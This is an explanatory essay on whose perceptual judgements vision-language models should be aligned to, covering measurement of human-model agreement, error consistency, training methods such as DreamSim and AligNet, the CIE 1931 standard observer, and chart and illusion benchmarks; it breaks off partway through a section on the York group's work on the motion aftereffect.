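# Whose perceptual judgements should AI models be aligned to?

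## What perceptual judgements are and how a model's agreement with them is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and compare designs, and many of these tasks depend on how something looks. A perceptual judgement is a person's report, in an experiment or survey, of how something looks, such as that two pictures are alike or that one line is longer than another. Perceptual alignment means both how closely a model's output matches such reports and the training developers use to improve the match. People's reports differ, and they sometimes disagree with what a ruler or light meter would show, so anyone who trains or scores a model has to decide whose answers count as correct. The person, group or rule they choose is the reference observer.

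A photograph shows a street running away from the camera towards the horizon. Someone has drawn two four-centimetre horizontal bars across the road, one low in the picture and one high. A user could ask a VLM three questions about the picture.

- Are the two bars equally long? A ruler settles this, and the answer is yes.
- Which bar looks longer? Most people pick the upper one, because the converging kerbs make it seem further away and therefore bigger (psychologists call this the Ponzo illusion). Some people do not.
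- Does this street look safe? No instrument can check the answer. A judgement of this sort is an appraisal.

A user who types "which bar is longer?" could be asking which bar measures longer or which one people will see as longer. "Neither" is correct for the first question, but it wrongly predicts what visitors will report when the picture hangs on a wall. Measurement can't settle the question about the street, so a "yes" from the model reflects the judgement of some person or group. Three candidates for the reference observer recur in the literature: the average of many observers, the physical facts, and a particular community or user.

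Developers mostly choose whose judgements to use without announcing it, when they hire one set of annotators rather than another. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) are more open about it in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*. They gathered about a million judgements of which images are alike, trained a model on them, and state that their annotators do not represent all viewers and that the model inherits this bias.

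### From the image to the text answer

A VLM has two main parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers called an embedding (in practice, often one list per patch of the picture), and a language model writes the answer word by word. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes a popular way of joining them, in which developers connect a language model already trained on text to the encoder through a small translation network, then train the combination, usually on questions about images.

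Researchers can therefore look for human-like perception in a model's embedding or in its text, but finding it in the embedding doesn't guarantee finding it in the text. In *Anchored, Not Graded*, Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) showed VLMs drawings of dotted surfaces folded like a half-open book. The only cues to how steeply each side sloped were the spacing and squashing of the dots. People consistently underestimate the slope. When the dot texture is even, they report about 0.56 of the true slant, so a side that slopes at 50° looks like 28°. The VLMs mostly returned a few stock values such as 0° or 45°, whatever the surface. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, gave only three distinct answers over 400 test images, and one of them 208 times. Yet when the team directly read the internal features of the vision part in four VLMs, those features tracked the geometry closely, even though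 the models' answers did not.

Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, found a similar loss on a different task, matching a marked squiggle in one image to its copy in another. Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 41% of the time, while a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal state at the point where it produces the answer reached 64%. A text answer can also come from something other than the picture. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found that many models keep the same answer to a classic illusion even after an experimenter edits the figure to change the correct answer, which suggests that they are drawing on memorised material. A model that gives the usual human response to the two bars may therefore only be repeating what it memorised.

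The gap varies between VLMs. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) asked 45 models which of three photographed objects was the odd one out. The choice implied by the embeddings of CLIP, a widely used encoder, matched the most common human choice on about 50% of items. None of the seven open VLMs did better than a model that always names the same position. But those seven were small and rather old by 2026 standards, and ten of the 23 closed commercial models beat every encoder. An encoder's score and a score for a VLM's answers are therefore separate findings, which is why *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) separately tests the encoder, the translation step and the language model's output, and compares each with the final answer.

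### Collecting judgements from people

Most researchers who study similarity ask people to compare images rather than rate how alike two images look on a scale, say from 0 to 10. One reason is that two people may perceive the same similarity but score it differently. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) adds that rating similarity requires conscious access to the degree of similarity one perceives, which people may not have. Appraisals can be collected by either method, since a survey can ask for a safety score or ask which of two streets looks safer.

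In a two-alternative forced choice, a person must pick one of two options, such as which of two images is more like a third. Wang and colleagues used this format to compare the outputs of 17 image-processing algorithms with a reference picture. They asked five people about each item and offered a "can't tell" button. They dropped ties and any item for which three or more people pressed the button. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but it removes the items that divided people most, so agreement on the remaining items overstates agreement in general.

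In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one that least belongs. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) treats this as the same task as choosing which of two images is more like a reference, although the odd-one-out version requires comparing all three pairs and the reference version only two. The best-known collection of odd-one-out judgements uses THINGS, a set of photographs covering 1,854 kinds of object, for which 5,301 online workers gave 1.46 million answers. The odd one out is easy to pick in some triplets, such as cat, dog and candelabra, but unclear in others, such as knife, table and candelabra.

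The workers in that collection judged well under 1% of the roughly 1.06 billion possible sets of three objects from the 1,854, and researchers estimate the rest by fitting a statistical model to the answers. Each worker gave about 275 answers on average, far too few to map one person's sense of similarity, so the model describes the workers' combined judgements.

In an arrangement task, a participant drags pictures around a screen until the distances between them reflect how alike they look. Muttenthaler and colleagues use one such dataset, in which 20 participants arranged 118 photographs. A full arrangement of 118 pictures gives 6,903 pairwise distances, which is enough to describe a single participant's judgements, but it has to represent every kind of difference in only two dimensions.

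In all of these formats, annotators must decide for themselves which kind of similarity to judge unless the experimenter specifies it. Two statues of cows, for example, may have the same pose but different colours. Wang and colleagues had annotators judge the same three images repeatedly, each time on a named aspect such as lighting, pose or background, and the odd one out can change with the aspect. Some of the apparent disagreement between people about "overall" similarity may arise because they are judging different aspects.

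### Agreement rates, similarity matrices and ceilings

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which the model's choice matches the human choice. For a VLM, the experimenter reads the choice from its text output. An encoder produces no text, so the experimenter computes the cosine similarity of each pair of image embeddings, which measures how closely they point in the same direction, and counts the image outside the most similar pair as the odd one out.

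Measuring a model's agreement with "the human choice" requires deciding which answer counts when raters disagree. Athreya and Malladi compare the model's answer with the most common human answer, while Wang and colleagues compare it with the answer of one rater drawn at random. If five people split three to two, a model that agrees with the majority scores 1 under the first rule and 0.6 on average under the second.

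The bottom of the scale can also be higher than chance. In Athreya and Malladi's object task, a model that always named the most frequent position would have scored 0.39, whereas random guessing among the three options would score a third on average.

Where a true answer exists, agreement and accuracy differ only on items that people usually get wrong. Athreya and Malladi express accuracy minus agreement as the share of items on which the model is right and the typical person is wrong, minus the share on which the model repeats the typical person's mistake. For the two bars in the street, a model's answer can match the ruler measurement or the majority's judgement, but not both.

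Researchers can measure agreement without forced choices by correlating similarity matrices. A similarity matrix is a table with a row and a column for each image, where each cell holds a number for how alike two images are. Researchers build one table from how people arrange the images and another from a model's embeddings, then correlate the cells. Muttenthaler and colleagues use a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the pairs, so a model whose similarities all lay between 0.90 and 0.95 would still score a perfect 1 if it ranked the pairs as people do. The method suits encoders but doesn't test a VLM's text answers.

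These numbers mean little unless we know how closely people agree with each other. That agreement is the human-human ceiling, the level a human-like model should reach. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 83% on a standard test in which people choose which of two distorted image patches is closer to an original.

The ceiling on a model's agreement with people depends heavily on how it is calculated. For THINGS, researchers collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and estimated from the spread that no model could match individual answers more than about 67% of the time. Athreya and Malladi, who score models against the most common answer on THINGS triplets, use a ceiling of 86%. A score of 70% would be above the first ceiling but far below the second. The ceilings differ because the first is for agreement with individuals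 and the second is for agreement with the group's most common answer.

The way human consensus is calculated can change how far a model appears to fall short of it. Wang and colleagues define consensus as the chance that two answers drawn at random from the votes on an item are the same. For vote shares y₁, y₂ and y₃, this is y₁² + y₂² + y₃². The average over their odd-one-out test is 67.5%, compared with 58.4% agreement for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best VLM they tested without extra training. But the formula allows the same vote to be drawn twice and counted as a match. With five votes, this happens in one draw out of five, and excluding those draws lowers the average to about 59%, roughly level with Gemini.

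"Ceiling" is also a slightly misleading word, because a model that picks the majority answer can agree with individual raters more often than they agree with one another. In the three-to-two split above, such a model agrees with a random rater 60% of the time, while two different raters agree only 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned model, at roughly 64.7%, also appears to agree with raters more often than they agree with one another once self-matches are excluded.

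### Error consistency

Raw agreement has another weakness when questions have right answers. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of items even if their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. High agreement then mostly restates high accuracy. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency to deal with this. It measures how far two observers fail on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would produce, and it borrows a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

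κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of items on which the model and the person are both right or both wrong. The term c_exp is the share to expect if their errors were independent. If the model's accuracy is a_M and the person's is a_H, then

c_exp = a_M·a_H + (1 − a_M)(1 − a_H)

A κ of 0 means the two share errors at chance level, 1 means they fail on exactly the same items, and a negative value means each tends to fail where the other succeeds.

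Suppose a model names 80% of a set of silhouettes correctly and a person names 70%. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be right or both to be wrong on a proportion 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 of the silhouettes. If the observed agreement is 0.75, then κ = (0.75 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.13 / 0.38, or about 0.34. The counts for 200 silhouettes are below, with the numbers expected from independent errors in brackets.

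| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 125 (112) | 35 (48) |
| Model wrong | 15 (28) | 25 (12) |

The model and the person share 25 failures where chance would give 12.

Whether a score of 0.34 is high depends on the test. Athreya and Malladi compared ten people with each other on silhouettes and found a mean κ of 0.489, with single pairs ranging from 0.15 to 0.81, so 0.34 would be clearly below the human average there. It would be close to human on a set of altered photographs, for which Chang Ortega and colleagues cite a human ceiling of about 0.39.

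Estimates of error consistency (κ) are also imprecise. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) simulated pairs of observers and found that the 95% confidence interval for κ still spans about 0.2 at 400 trials, twice as many as in the example. When they reanalysed popular benchmarks, the general gap between people and machines remained, but many of the reported differences between vision models were not statistically significant.

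Klein and colleagues also show that κ still depends partly on accuracy. When two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time. When their accuracies differ, the difference limits how high κ can be. In the example, the two can agree on at most 90% of items, so κ cannot exceed 0.74. If only one observer makes errors, κ is 0, so a model that measured every pair of bars perfectly would score 0 against any person who made a mistake. If neither observer makes errors, κ is undefined.

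Error consistency has two limits that follow from its definition. It records only whether each answer is right or wrong, so a model that calls the silhouette of a bear a dog and a person who calls it an elephant count as agreeing. It also requires a right answer, because without one there are no errors to compare. It therefore fits questions like the first one about the street, and it fits the second if the ruler supplies the right answer. It can't be used for "does this street look safe?", so researchers must instead measure the model's agreement with somebody.

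Geirhos and colleagues caution that a high κ would not prove that two systems use the same strategy. Shared errors are necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient, just as two sorting programs can return identical lists using different algorithms.

### The standard observer of 1931

A century ago, colour scientists faced the question of whose colour vision to use as the reference, and they settled it by official decision. In the late 1920s, William David Wright and John Guild ran separate colour-matching experiments, Wright with ten observers and Guild with seven. Each observer looked at a divided field about two degrees across (roughly a thumb's width at arm's length), with a pure spectral colour on one side, and adjusted red, green and blue lights until the two sides matched. In 1931 the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) averaged the two sets of results and adopted the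 average as its standard colorimetric observer.

The reference for human colour vision was based on seventeen people. *CIE colorimetric system*, from the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, describes them as young people with normal vision and calls the observer derived from them a fictitious subject.

The fiction is very useful because it reduces any coloured light to three numbers. Two lights with the same three numbers match for an observer to whom the standard applies, under the same viewing conditions. According to the CIE, this lets people compare colour values obtained at different times and in different places. For example, a paint maker and a printer can compare colours without first agreeing on whose vision to use.

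Matches made on a small patch do not hold exactly for a large one, so the CIE added a second observer in 1964. The scope of the current standard, as published by BSI, the British standards body, assigns the 1931 observer to fields of about 1° to 4° and the 1964 observer to larger fields. A further set of functions is based on the light sensitivities of the three types of cone cell in the eye. In *Colour matching functions (and individual differences)*, Stockman identifies this set with a CIE standard of 2006 and with measurements that he and Lindsay Sharpe published in 2000. In *Colorimetry*, Brainard and Stockman note that it also rests mainly on experiments with human observers.

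The 1931 observer is still part of the international standard and represents only people with normal colour vision. Some pairs of colours that differ under the standard will look identical to someone who lacks one of the three cone types.

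## The case for the average of many observers

The CIE made its 1931 observer by averaging two sets of colour matches, and most researchers who train vision models on human judgements do something similar with more people. They collect answers from hundreds or thousands of annotators and reduce them to one answer or one set of probabilities per item. They then train a model to reproduce the result, which makes the crowd as a whole the reference observer.

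One argument for averaging is that it reduces random error. Annotators misclick, lose interest and answer the same question differently on different days. If each report equals a shared value plus an independent error, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of reports, so the average of 25 annotators' reports is five times as precise as one annotator's report.

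Supporters also believe that people organise what they see in much the same way once the noise is removed. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) set out to collect judgements that are automatic, stable over time and shared by all observers. They call such judgements "cognitively impenetrable", a psychology term for perception that a person's knowledge and reasoning can't alter. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) assume that people share a hierarchy for sorting objects, from fine distinctions (two breeds of dog) to broad ones (living and non-living things).

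The average is also practical. A developer usually releases one model to many users and knows nothing about their eyesight or background, so the average judgement is a reasonable guess at what any one of them would perceive. A single standard also lets everyone compare results, as the CIE standard observer does for paint.

All of this assumes that the differences averaged away are mostly errors. The main training methods handle those differences in quite different ways.

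### Training on unanimous votes

Fu and colleagues built a dataset called NIGHTS and used it to train DreamSim, a model that outputs a distance between two images. They first generated 100,000 triplets of images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. The images in each triplet came from the same prompt, "An image of a" followed by a category name, so they showed the same kind of thing but differed in pose, viewpoint, colour or layout. One image was the reference, and annotators chose which of the other two was more similar to it.

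The annotators worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each one judged 50 real triplets in about three minutes for $0.50. They also judged ten checks, mixed in with the real triplets, in which one option was an exact copy of the reference and the other came from a different prompt. About 20% of participants failed at least one check, and the team threw out all their answers.

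The team collected votes over ten rounds and dropped a triplet as soon as two valid votes on it disagreed. They also required at least six votes for each triplet in the final set. Of the 100,000 triplets, 20,019 remained, with about seven unanimous votes each.

DreamSim joins the embeddings of three existing encoders (CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO) and takes the distance between two images to be one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Let d₀ and d₁ be the distances from the reference to option 0 and option 1. Let y be +1 if the annotators chose option 1 and −1 if they chose option 0. Training tries to reduce the following quantity, called a hinge loss:

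L = max(0, m − y(d₀ − d₁))

The margin m is 0.05. The loss falls to zero once the chosen image is closer to the reference than the rejected one by at least that much.

Suppose the model puts option 0 at a distance of 0.30 and option 1 at 0.28. If the annotators chose option 1, the model has the order right, but the gap of 0.02 is smaller than the 0.05 margin, so the loss is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. Training widens the gap a little. If the annotators chose option 0, the model has the order wrong and the loss is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. If the distances were 0.32 and 0.26 and the annotators chose option 1, the loss would be zero and the triplet would stop affecting the model.

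Fu and colleagues trained with LoRA, which freezes the original network and adds small trainable matrices amounting to less than 1% of the parameters. On triplets held back from training, the three encoders' combined agreement with the annotators rose from 90.8% before this training to 96.2%.

That figure describes agreement only on triplets about which no annotator dissented. The rest were filtered out of NIGHTS, so its unanimity isn't evidence that people agree. The team's filtering record is more informative. The second vote alone removed 18,904 of the 100,000 triplets, so two annotators disagreed on roughly one in five. By the end, filtering had removed about 80%. People didn't necessarily disagree seriously about all of these, because one careless click was enough to remove a triplet, and each round brought another chance of one.

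The filter also lets through some triplets on which people really differ. If a consistent minority of 10% of viewers sees certain triplets the other way, seven annotators drawn at random for each triplet will still all give the majority answer on about 48% of them (0.9⁷). DreamSim would learn the majority's answer on those triplets as if everyone shared it.

Fu and colleagues wanted to study the automatic part of vision, so it was sensible to drop contested items. In a second experiment, people saw images for half a second each and said whether two of them were identical. Models that matched people's judgements on the first task tended to match them on the second, which supports the idea of a shared component. But we can't tell from this how much of ordinary seeing that component covers. The team also left out categories such as "man" and "baby" because the image generator tended to deform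 people, so human faces appear in under 0.5% of the dataset.

### Training a teacher to label more images

AligNet, a method developed by Muttenthaler and colleagues, keeps the disagreement among observers and expresses it as probabilities. It appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) described it as a step towards "more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems".

The human data come from a larger release of the THINGS odd-one-out judgements, with 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people. Nearly every triplet has an answer from only one person, so the team fitted a statistical model to all the answers to estimate the probability that a person will pick each image in any given triplet. The probabilities would strongly favour the candelabra when it appears with a cat and a dog, but would be more even when it appears with a knife and a table.

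The teacher is an existing image encoder, SigLIP-So400m, trained on captioned pictures. Muttenthaler and colleagues keep the encoder fixed and learn only a transformation of its embeddings, x′ = Wx + b, where W is a matrix and b is a list of offsets. From the transformed embeddings they compute the similarity of each of the three pairs in a triplet. They then convert the similarities to probabilities that each pair is the most alike, using the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by their sum. For example, similarities of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 become probabilities of about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14.

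The loss for a triplet is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p stands for the probabilities estimated from people and q for the teacher's. It is zero only when p and q are the same. An extra penalty keeps W close to a simple rescaling of the embeddings, so that the teacher keeps the fine distinctions it already had. Training raised the teacher's agreement with individual THINGS answers from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a ceiling of about 67%.

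The team then used the teacher in place of human annotators. They ran it over ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, and sorted the photographs into clusters of similar images. They drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's three probabilities for each triplet.

The last step is to train a student, which can be almost any vision model. The student computes three probabilities for each triplet, and training adjusts its weights to bring these probabilities closer to the teacher's. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 and the student's are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the divergence between them is about 0.11 (with natural logarithms). A penalty also keeps the student near its starting point, as in the previous training.

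To test the AligNet student models, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people in a dataset called Levels. The largest gains came on triplets of broadly different things, where the original models matched the majority answer 36% to 57% of the time and the student models 66% to 69%. Individual people matched the majority of the others 62% of the time. On triplets from within a single category, most models improved from between 46% and 58% to between 59% and 63%, just short of the 66% for people. The student models also became less certain on the triplets that took people longer. For the broad triplets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

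The training also helped with ordinary computer vision. When models had to classify new images after seeing a single labelled example of each class, AligNet improved results in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong.

In a further experiment, people judged triplets on which an AligNet model and a comparison model without the human-derived structure gave different answers. Every participant agreed with the AligNet model more often. So the pooled standard brought the model closer to each of them than having no human standard did. A model fitted to one participant might have come closer still, but the experiment did not include one.

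AligNet also made models that had been trained in different ways organise images much more similarly than before. This suits anyone who wants a common standard. But the teacher's errors, and its omission of judgements that few THINGS raters made, also pass into ten million labels and then into every student.

### Rocks and social videos

Some VLMs give human-like similarity ratings without any of this training. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked off-the-shelf VLMs to rate the similarity of rocks in photographs from 1 to 9. They used 360 photographs, 12 from each of 30 geological types, and collected ratings for all 64,620 pairs. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, they averaged up to 20 candidate answers per pair, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, to get a finer scale than whole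 numbers.

From the ratings they built a map of the rocks in eight dimensions, placing rocks rated as similar close together. They then rotated and stretched this map to fit one based on human judgements, and measured the correlation between the two along each dimension. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size, but only 0.32 for red-green hue. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, reached 0.75 on hue.

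Sanders and colleagues used the maps to predict how human learners would sort 120 rocks into ten categories and what mistakes they would make. They assumed that the more a rock resembles the known examples of a category, the more likely a learner is to put it there. The maps from GPT-4o and from Llama 4, an open model from Meta, gave better predictions than the map built from people's own similarity ratings. The researchers suggest that VLMs capture a "denoised" form of human perception, which is the strongest version of the statistical argument for averaging.

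A less interesting explanation is that the human map was rough, because most pairs of rocks had received only one or two human ratings. A model that rates every pair under the same instructions will look clean beside it. The result doesn't show that a VLM would beat a human map based on 20 ratings per pair. It also concerns properties that an instrument could measure, such as lightness and grain size, so we can't infer anything from it about judgements such as whether a street looks safe. If these models do reproduce some kind of average, it is an average over training data that nobody assembled as a sample of viewers.

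Social scenes are harder for the pooled approach because viewers judge them partly by what they think the people in them are doing. For *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2025) collected 49,484 odd-one-out judgements on 250 three-second clips of two people interacting, and told participants to "focus on what the people are doing". In a May 2026 conference abstract, *Behavior-Guided Fine-Tuning Makes Vision Models More Human-Like in Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2026) write that the judgements define which videos "people treat alike", again treating the crowd as a single observer.

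Their training combines two losses. A hinge loss like DreamSim's, with a margin of 0.2, fits single choices. A second loss, computed over batches of 24 videos, rewards a high correlation between the model's distances and those implied by people's choices, so that the model also fits the overall layout of the videos. They trained on 200 of the clips and tested on the other 50.

Garcia and Isik trained a video model, V-JEPA 2.1, to copy people's choices about which clips were similar. This raised the share of variation in people's similarity judgements that the model explained from 5.8% to 16.5%, compared with 13.4% for a language model using one-sentence captions of the clips. When they trained the video model to copy the caption-based similarities instead, it reached only 12.3%, so the human judgements contributed something that the captions lacked. The model trained on human judgements also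 got better at identifying the kind of interaction in cartoons of moving geometric shapes. With a simple classifier on top, it was right 81% of the time, up from 55%. Average agreement between people on that test is about 83%.

Garcia and Isik describe their results as close to the ceiling, but the ceiling is low. By comparing two halves of the judgements, they estimated that even a perfect model of the pooled data could explain only 21.3% of the variation. Thin data may account for much of this, since the 50 test clips had only 368 triplets between them and almost half of the possible pairs had no judgements. Real disagreement about what the people in the clips were doing may account for some of it, but we can't separate the two causes in a pooled dataset.

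### Who the annotators were

Users of the 1931 standard know roughly whom it represents. The newer datasets come with varying amounts of information about their participants, and Garcia and Isik disclose the most. They recruited 245 people through a research platform at a US university. The participants' mean age was 19.5, 64% were women, and 75% were Asian or White. Garcia and Isik write that their data reflect mainly Western social norms and that pooling obscures individual differences.

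Fu and colleagues report the recruitment platform and the pay, but not the annotators' country or any eyesight test. Their checks caught inattentive people, but a colour-blind annotator would have passed easily because the wrong option in each check showed something entirely different from the reference. If that annotator disagreed with the others on a triplet that depended on telling red from green, the unanimity rule would have removed the triplet, including the dissenting answer.

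Muttenthaler and colleagues report the number of participants for THINGS, but not where the participants lived or how well they saw. The researchers acknowledge that people's representations may vary systematically across individuals and cultures.

These details matter a great deal if people's judgements differ systematically, but little if they differ only by random error, because any large group would then give about the same average.

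### When an average describes nobody

Suppose 100 people judge photographs of similar streets. Sixty of them answer "unsafe" 70% of the time, and the other forty answer "unsafe" 20% of the time. The pooled figure is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50

A model trained on these answers would treat the streets as 50-50, though nobody in the example sees them that way. The figure is 20 points too low for the larger group and 30 points too high for the smaller one.

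Ten thousand annotators in the same proportions would still give 50%, only more precisely. But recruiting 80% of them from the first group would raise the pooled figure to 60%, although no one's view of the streets had changed. Adding annotators reduces the error around the average, as the square-root rule describes, but it doesn't show whether the average is the right target.

Defenders of pooling can reply that a developer who must give one answer to unknown users will do least harm with the average. This is true on one common measure of error, the squared distance between the model's figure and each person's own rate, averaged over the 100 people. A model that outputs 50% scores 0.06, and no other single figure scores lower. The larger group's 70% would score 0.10, and the smaller group's 20% would score 0.15. But the reply depends on the developer having to give one answer, and a VLM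 can often ask who the answer is for or infer it from the conversation.

Another possible reply is to train on probabilities rather than a single winning answer, as AligNet does. This preserves the disagreement, and an even split is a more accurate output than "safe" when people are divided about the street. But the probabilities don't show who gave which answer. A hundred people who are each undecided would produce the same 50% as the two groups above. The statistical model behind AligNet has this limitation because it fits everyone's answers together without recording who gave them. Telling the two cases apart requires repeated answers from the same people, because an unusual answer that someone gives every time isn't noise.

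The best reply may be that two-group cases are easy to invent but less common in practice. When most people cluster around one answer, the average is close to most of their answers. Even before filtering, annotators for NIGHTS agreed on roughly four triplets in five. This is a fair defence of pooling judgements about pose, colour and layout, like those in NIGHTS, but a much weaker one for appraisals, where there is less reason to expect one cluster.

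### When similarity depends on context

DreamSim and AligNet give each image a fixed embedding, so the similarity between any two images never changes, whereas people's judgements depend on what other images are present. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser et al., 2026) gives the example of a canoe, a dog and a horse-drawn cart. A model with fixed embeddings picks the dog as the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles. When a picture of a deer is present, people group the animals together and pick the canoe instead.

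To capture this, Born and colleagues let a context image change how the model compares the others. The similarity of images i and j in context c is

s = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two embeddings and A_c is a matrix that a small network computes from the context image. Loosely, A_c sets how much each feature counts. With the deer as context, features to do with animals count for more and features to do with vehicles count for less. This improved accuracy at predicting people's choices by up to 15% over a model that ignored context, and models that had already been through AligNet training improved too.

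The way the data were produced partly explains the size of the effect. Participants in the original experiment saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues turned each trial into triplets by combining the two chosen images with one the participant had not chosen, which they treated as the odd one out. The participants were judging similarity to the central image, here the deer, so a model that never sees it lacks part of the information behind their choices.

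Context is a serious problem for fixed embeddings, but less of one for pooling observers' answers. Born and colleagues also pool everybody's answers, using them to learn a single rule for the effect of context. They mention the opposite remedy of removing the effects of context from human judgements before training on them. A VLM can receive the context in its prompt, much as Wang and colleagues told their annotators which aspect of an image to compare.

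However, context weakens the claim that one pooled standard can serve every purpose. Fu and colleagues found that training models on NIGHTS brought them closer to people's judgements of small image distortions but took them further from the judgements in THINGS. Both datasets pool many people's answers, but for NIGHTS people judged differences in appearance between pictures of the same kind of thing, whereas for THINGS they compared different kinds of things.

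## The case for the physical facts

The two bars in the street photograph are equally long, no matter who is looking. Those who favour using the physical facts as the reference think a model should report what is there even when people see something else, so it should call the bars equal even if everyone who has seen the picture says the upper one looks longer.

The main argument for aligning models to the physical facts is that a model can't warn its users about errors it shares with them. In the earlier example of 200 silhouettes, the model correctly judged 35 of the 60 that the person got wrong. If its errors had been independent of the person's, it would have correctly judged 48 of those 60 with the same overall accuracy.

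The independent model would also wrongly contradict the person on 28 silhouettes, compared with 15 for the model that shares errors, and the person may not know which answer to believe. This problem disappears if the model is always right, because every disagreement then points to a mistake by the person. So the argument is strongest for questions that a model can settle by reliable measurement.

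### Misleading charts

Researchers who study charts come closest to making this argument explicitly. Suppose a company's sales rose from 100 to 104, and the company plots them as two bars on an axis that starts at 98 instead of zero. The bars are 2 and 6 units tall, so a 4% rise looks like a tripling. A reader who asks a VLM how much sales grew needs an answer based on the axis values rather than the heights of the bars.

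Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, built a benchmark of 1,600 paired charts to test this. Each misleading chart has a faithful partner drawn from the same data, so a consistent difference between a model's answers to the two must come from the design. The set covers eight kinds of deception, with tricks such as cut-off or inverted axes, stretched proportions and misleading colours. Across 32,000 responses, the ten VLMs tested were highly vulnerable, particularly to altered axes, misleading data encoding and misleading colours.

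*The Perils of Chart Deception* (2025) reports the same weakness in over 16,000 responses from models that were given no hint that a chart might mislead. It explains that this is a concern because people with limited visual literacy may rely on VLMs to interpret charts. Such people are also unlikely to notice when the same trick has misled the model.

In a chart, though, "what is there" could mean the bars on the page or the numbers they stand for. One of the company's bars really is three times as tall as the other, but the reader wants the numbers. A model that measured both bars perfectly and ignored the axis would make the same mistake as a hasty reader.

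Photographs raise a similar difficulty. York University's *How AI is helping York academics understand human vision* gives the example of a white shirt, which looks white in both sunlight and shadow. A photograph may show the shaded shirt in grey pixels. "Grey" is then correct for the pixels, but most people who ask about the colour mean the shirt, which is white.

The bars across the road have the same ambiguity. They are the same length on the photograph, but if they were planks lying on the road, the upper one would be further away and therefore longer. Allowing for distance makes people misjudge the marks, though it would help them judge real planks. A ruler can measure either, but someone has to specify whether the question is about the picture or the scene.

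### What illusion benchmarks count as correct

Elsewhere the view is mostly implicit in how researchers score answers. For the edited illusions in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, for example, the "correct" answer is the one a measurement would give. The usual measure of susceptibility, the illusion effect, is the error rate when a figure's context misleads minus the error rate when the context helps, and it too counts an answer as an error if it departs from the measurement. This scoring is a weak argument for the physical facts, since a researcher may score against the measurement simply because it is easy to check.

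Some researchers score illusions the other way round. Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, used Rotating Snakes, a still picture of patterned rings that most people see turning. They gave it to ten models that estimate motion from a sequence of video frames. The target was a steady anticlockwise rotation, which is what people report for their version of the picture. The score is

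ρ = Σ⟨Pᵢ, Rᵢ⟩ / (‖P‖ ‖R‖)

where Pᵢ is the motion a model reports at point i and Rᵢ is the motion in the human percept. A score of 1 means that the directions agree everywhere, and −1 means that the model has the rings turning the opposite way. A model that correctly reported no motion anywhere would get no score at all, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

Most of the models scored near zero on matching the illusion, although nearly all of them did well on rings that really turned. Only one model, whose design imitates human motion processing, partly matched the illusion, and it often got the direction wrong for the red-green version. The models that didn't match the illusion are better for a user who wants to know whether anything in the picture is moving.

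Rosario and colleagues think that models with human biases are valuable because they may cope better with real-world scenes and help explain human vision. Maechler and Soni (2025), in *Video DNNs do not see motion illusions*, write that an accurate model of the visual system should reproduce the same systematic errors as people. This is surely right for a scientific model of human vision, which is supposed to behave like the thing it models, but it doesn't follow that an assistant should make those errors when someone consults it about a chart.

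### The York group's case for human errors

Kohitij Kar, a neuroscientist at York University in Toronto, argues more broadly that when AI works with people, "we cannot focus only on whether it gets the right answer", according to a statement reported by the science magazine Nautilus. He wants researchers to find the computations that produce human perception, including its errors, and potentially build them into AI. On this view, an illusion is a by-product of something useful. For example, the brain adjusts to what it has just seen, which may help keep perception stable in a moving world.

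His group's evidence concerns the motion aftereffect. After someone watches steady movement in one direction, a stationary object seems slightly displaced in the opposite direction. The image of the object hasn't changed, so any shift in its reported position must come from the observer.

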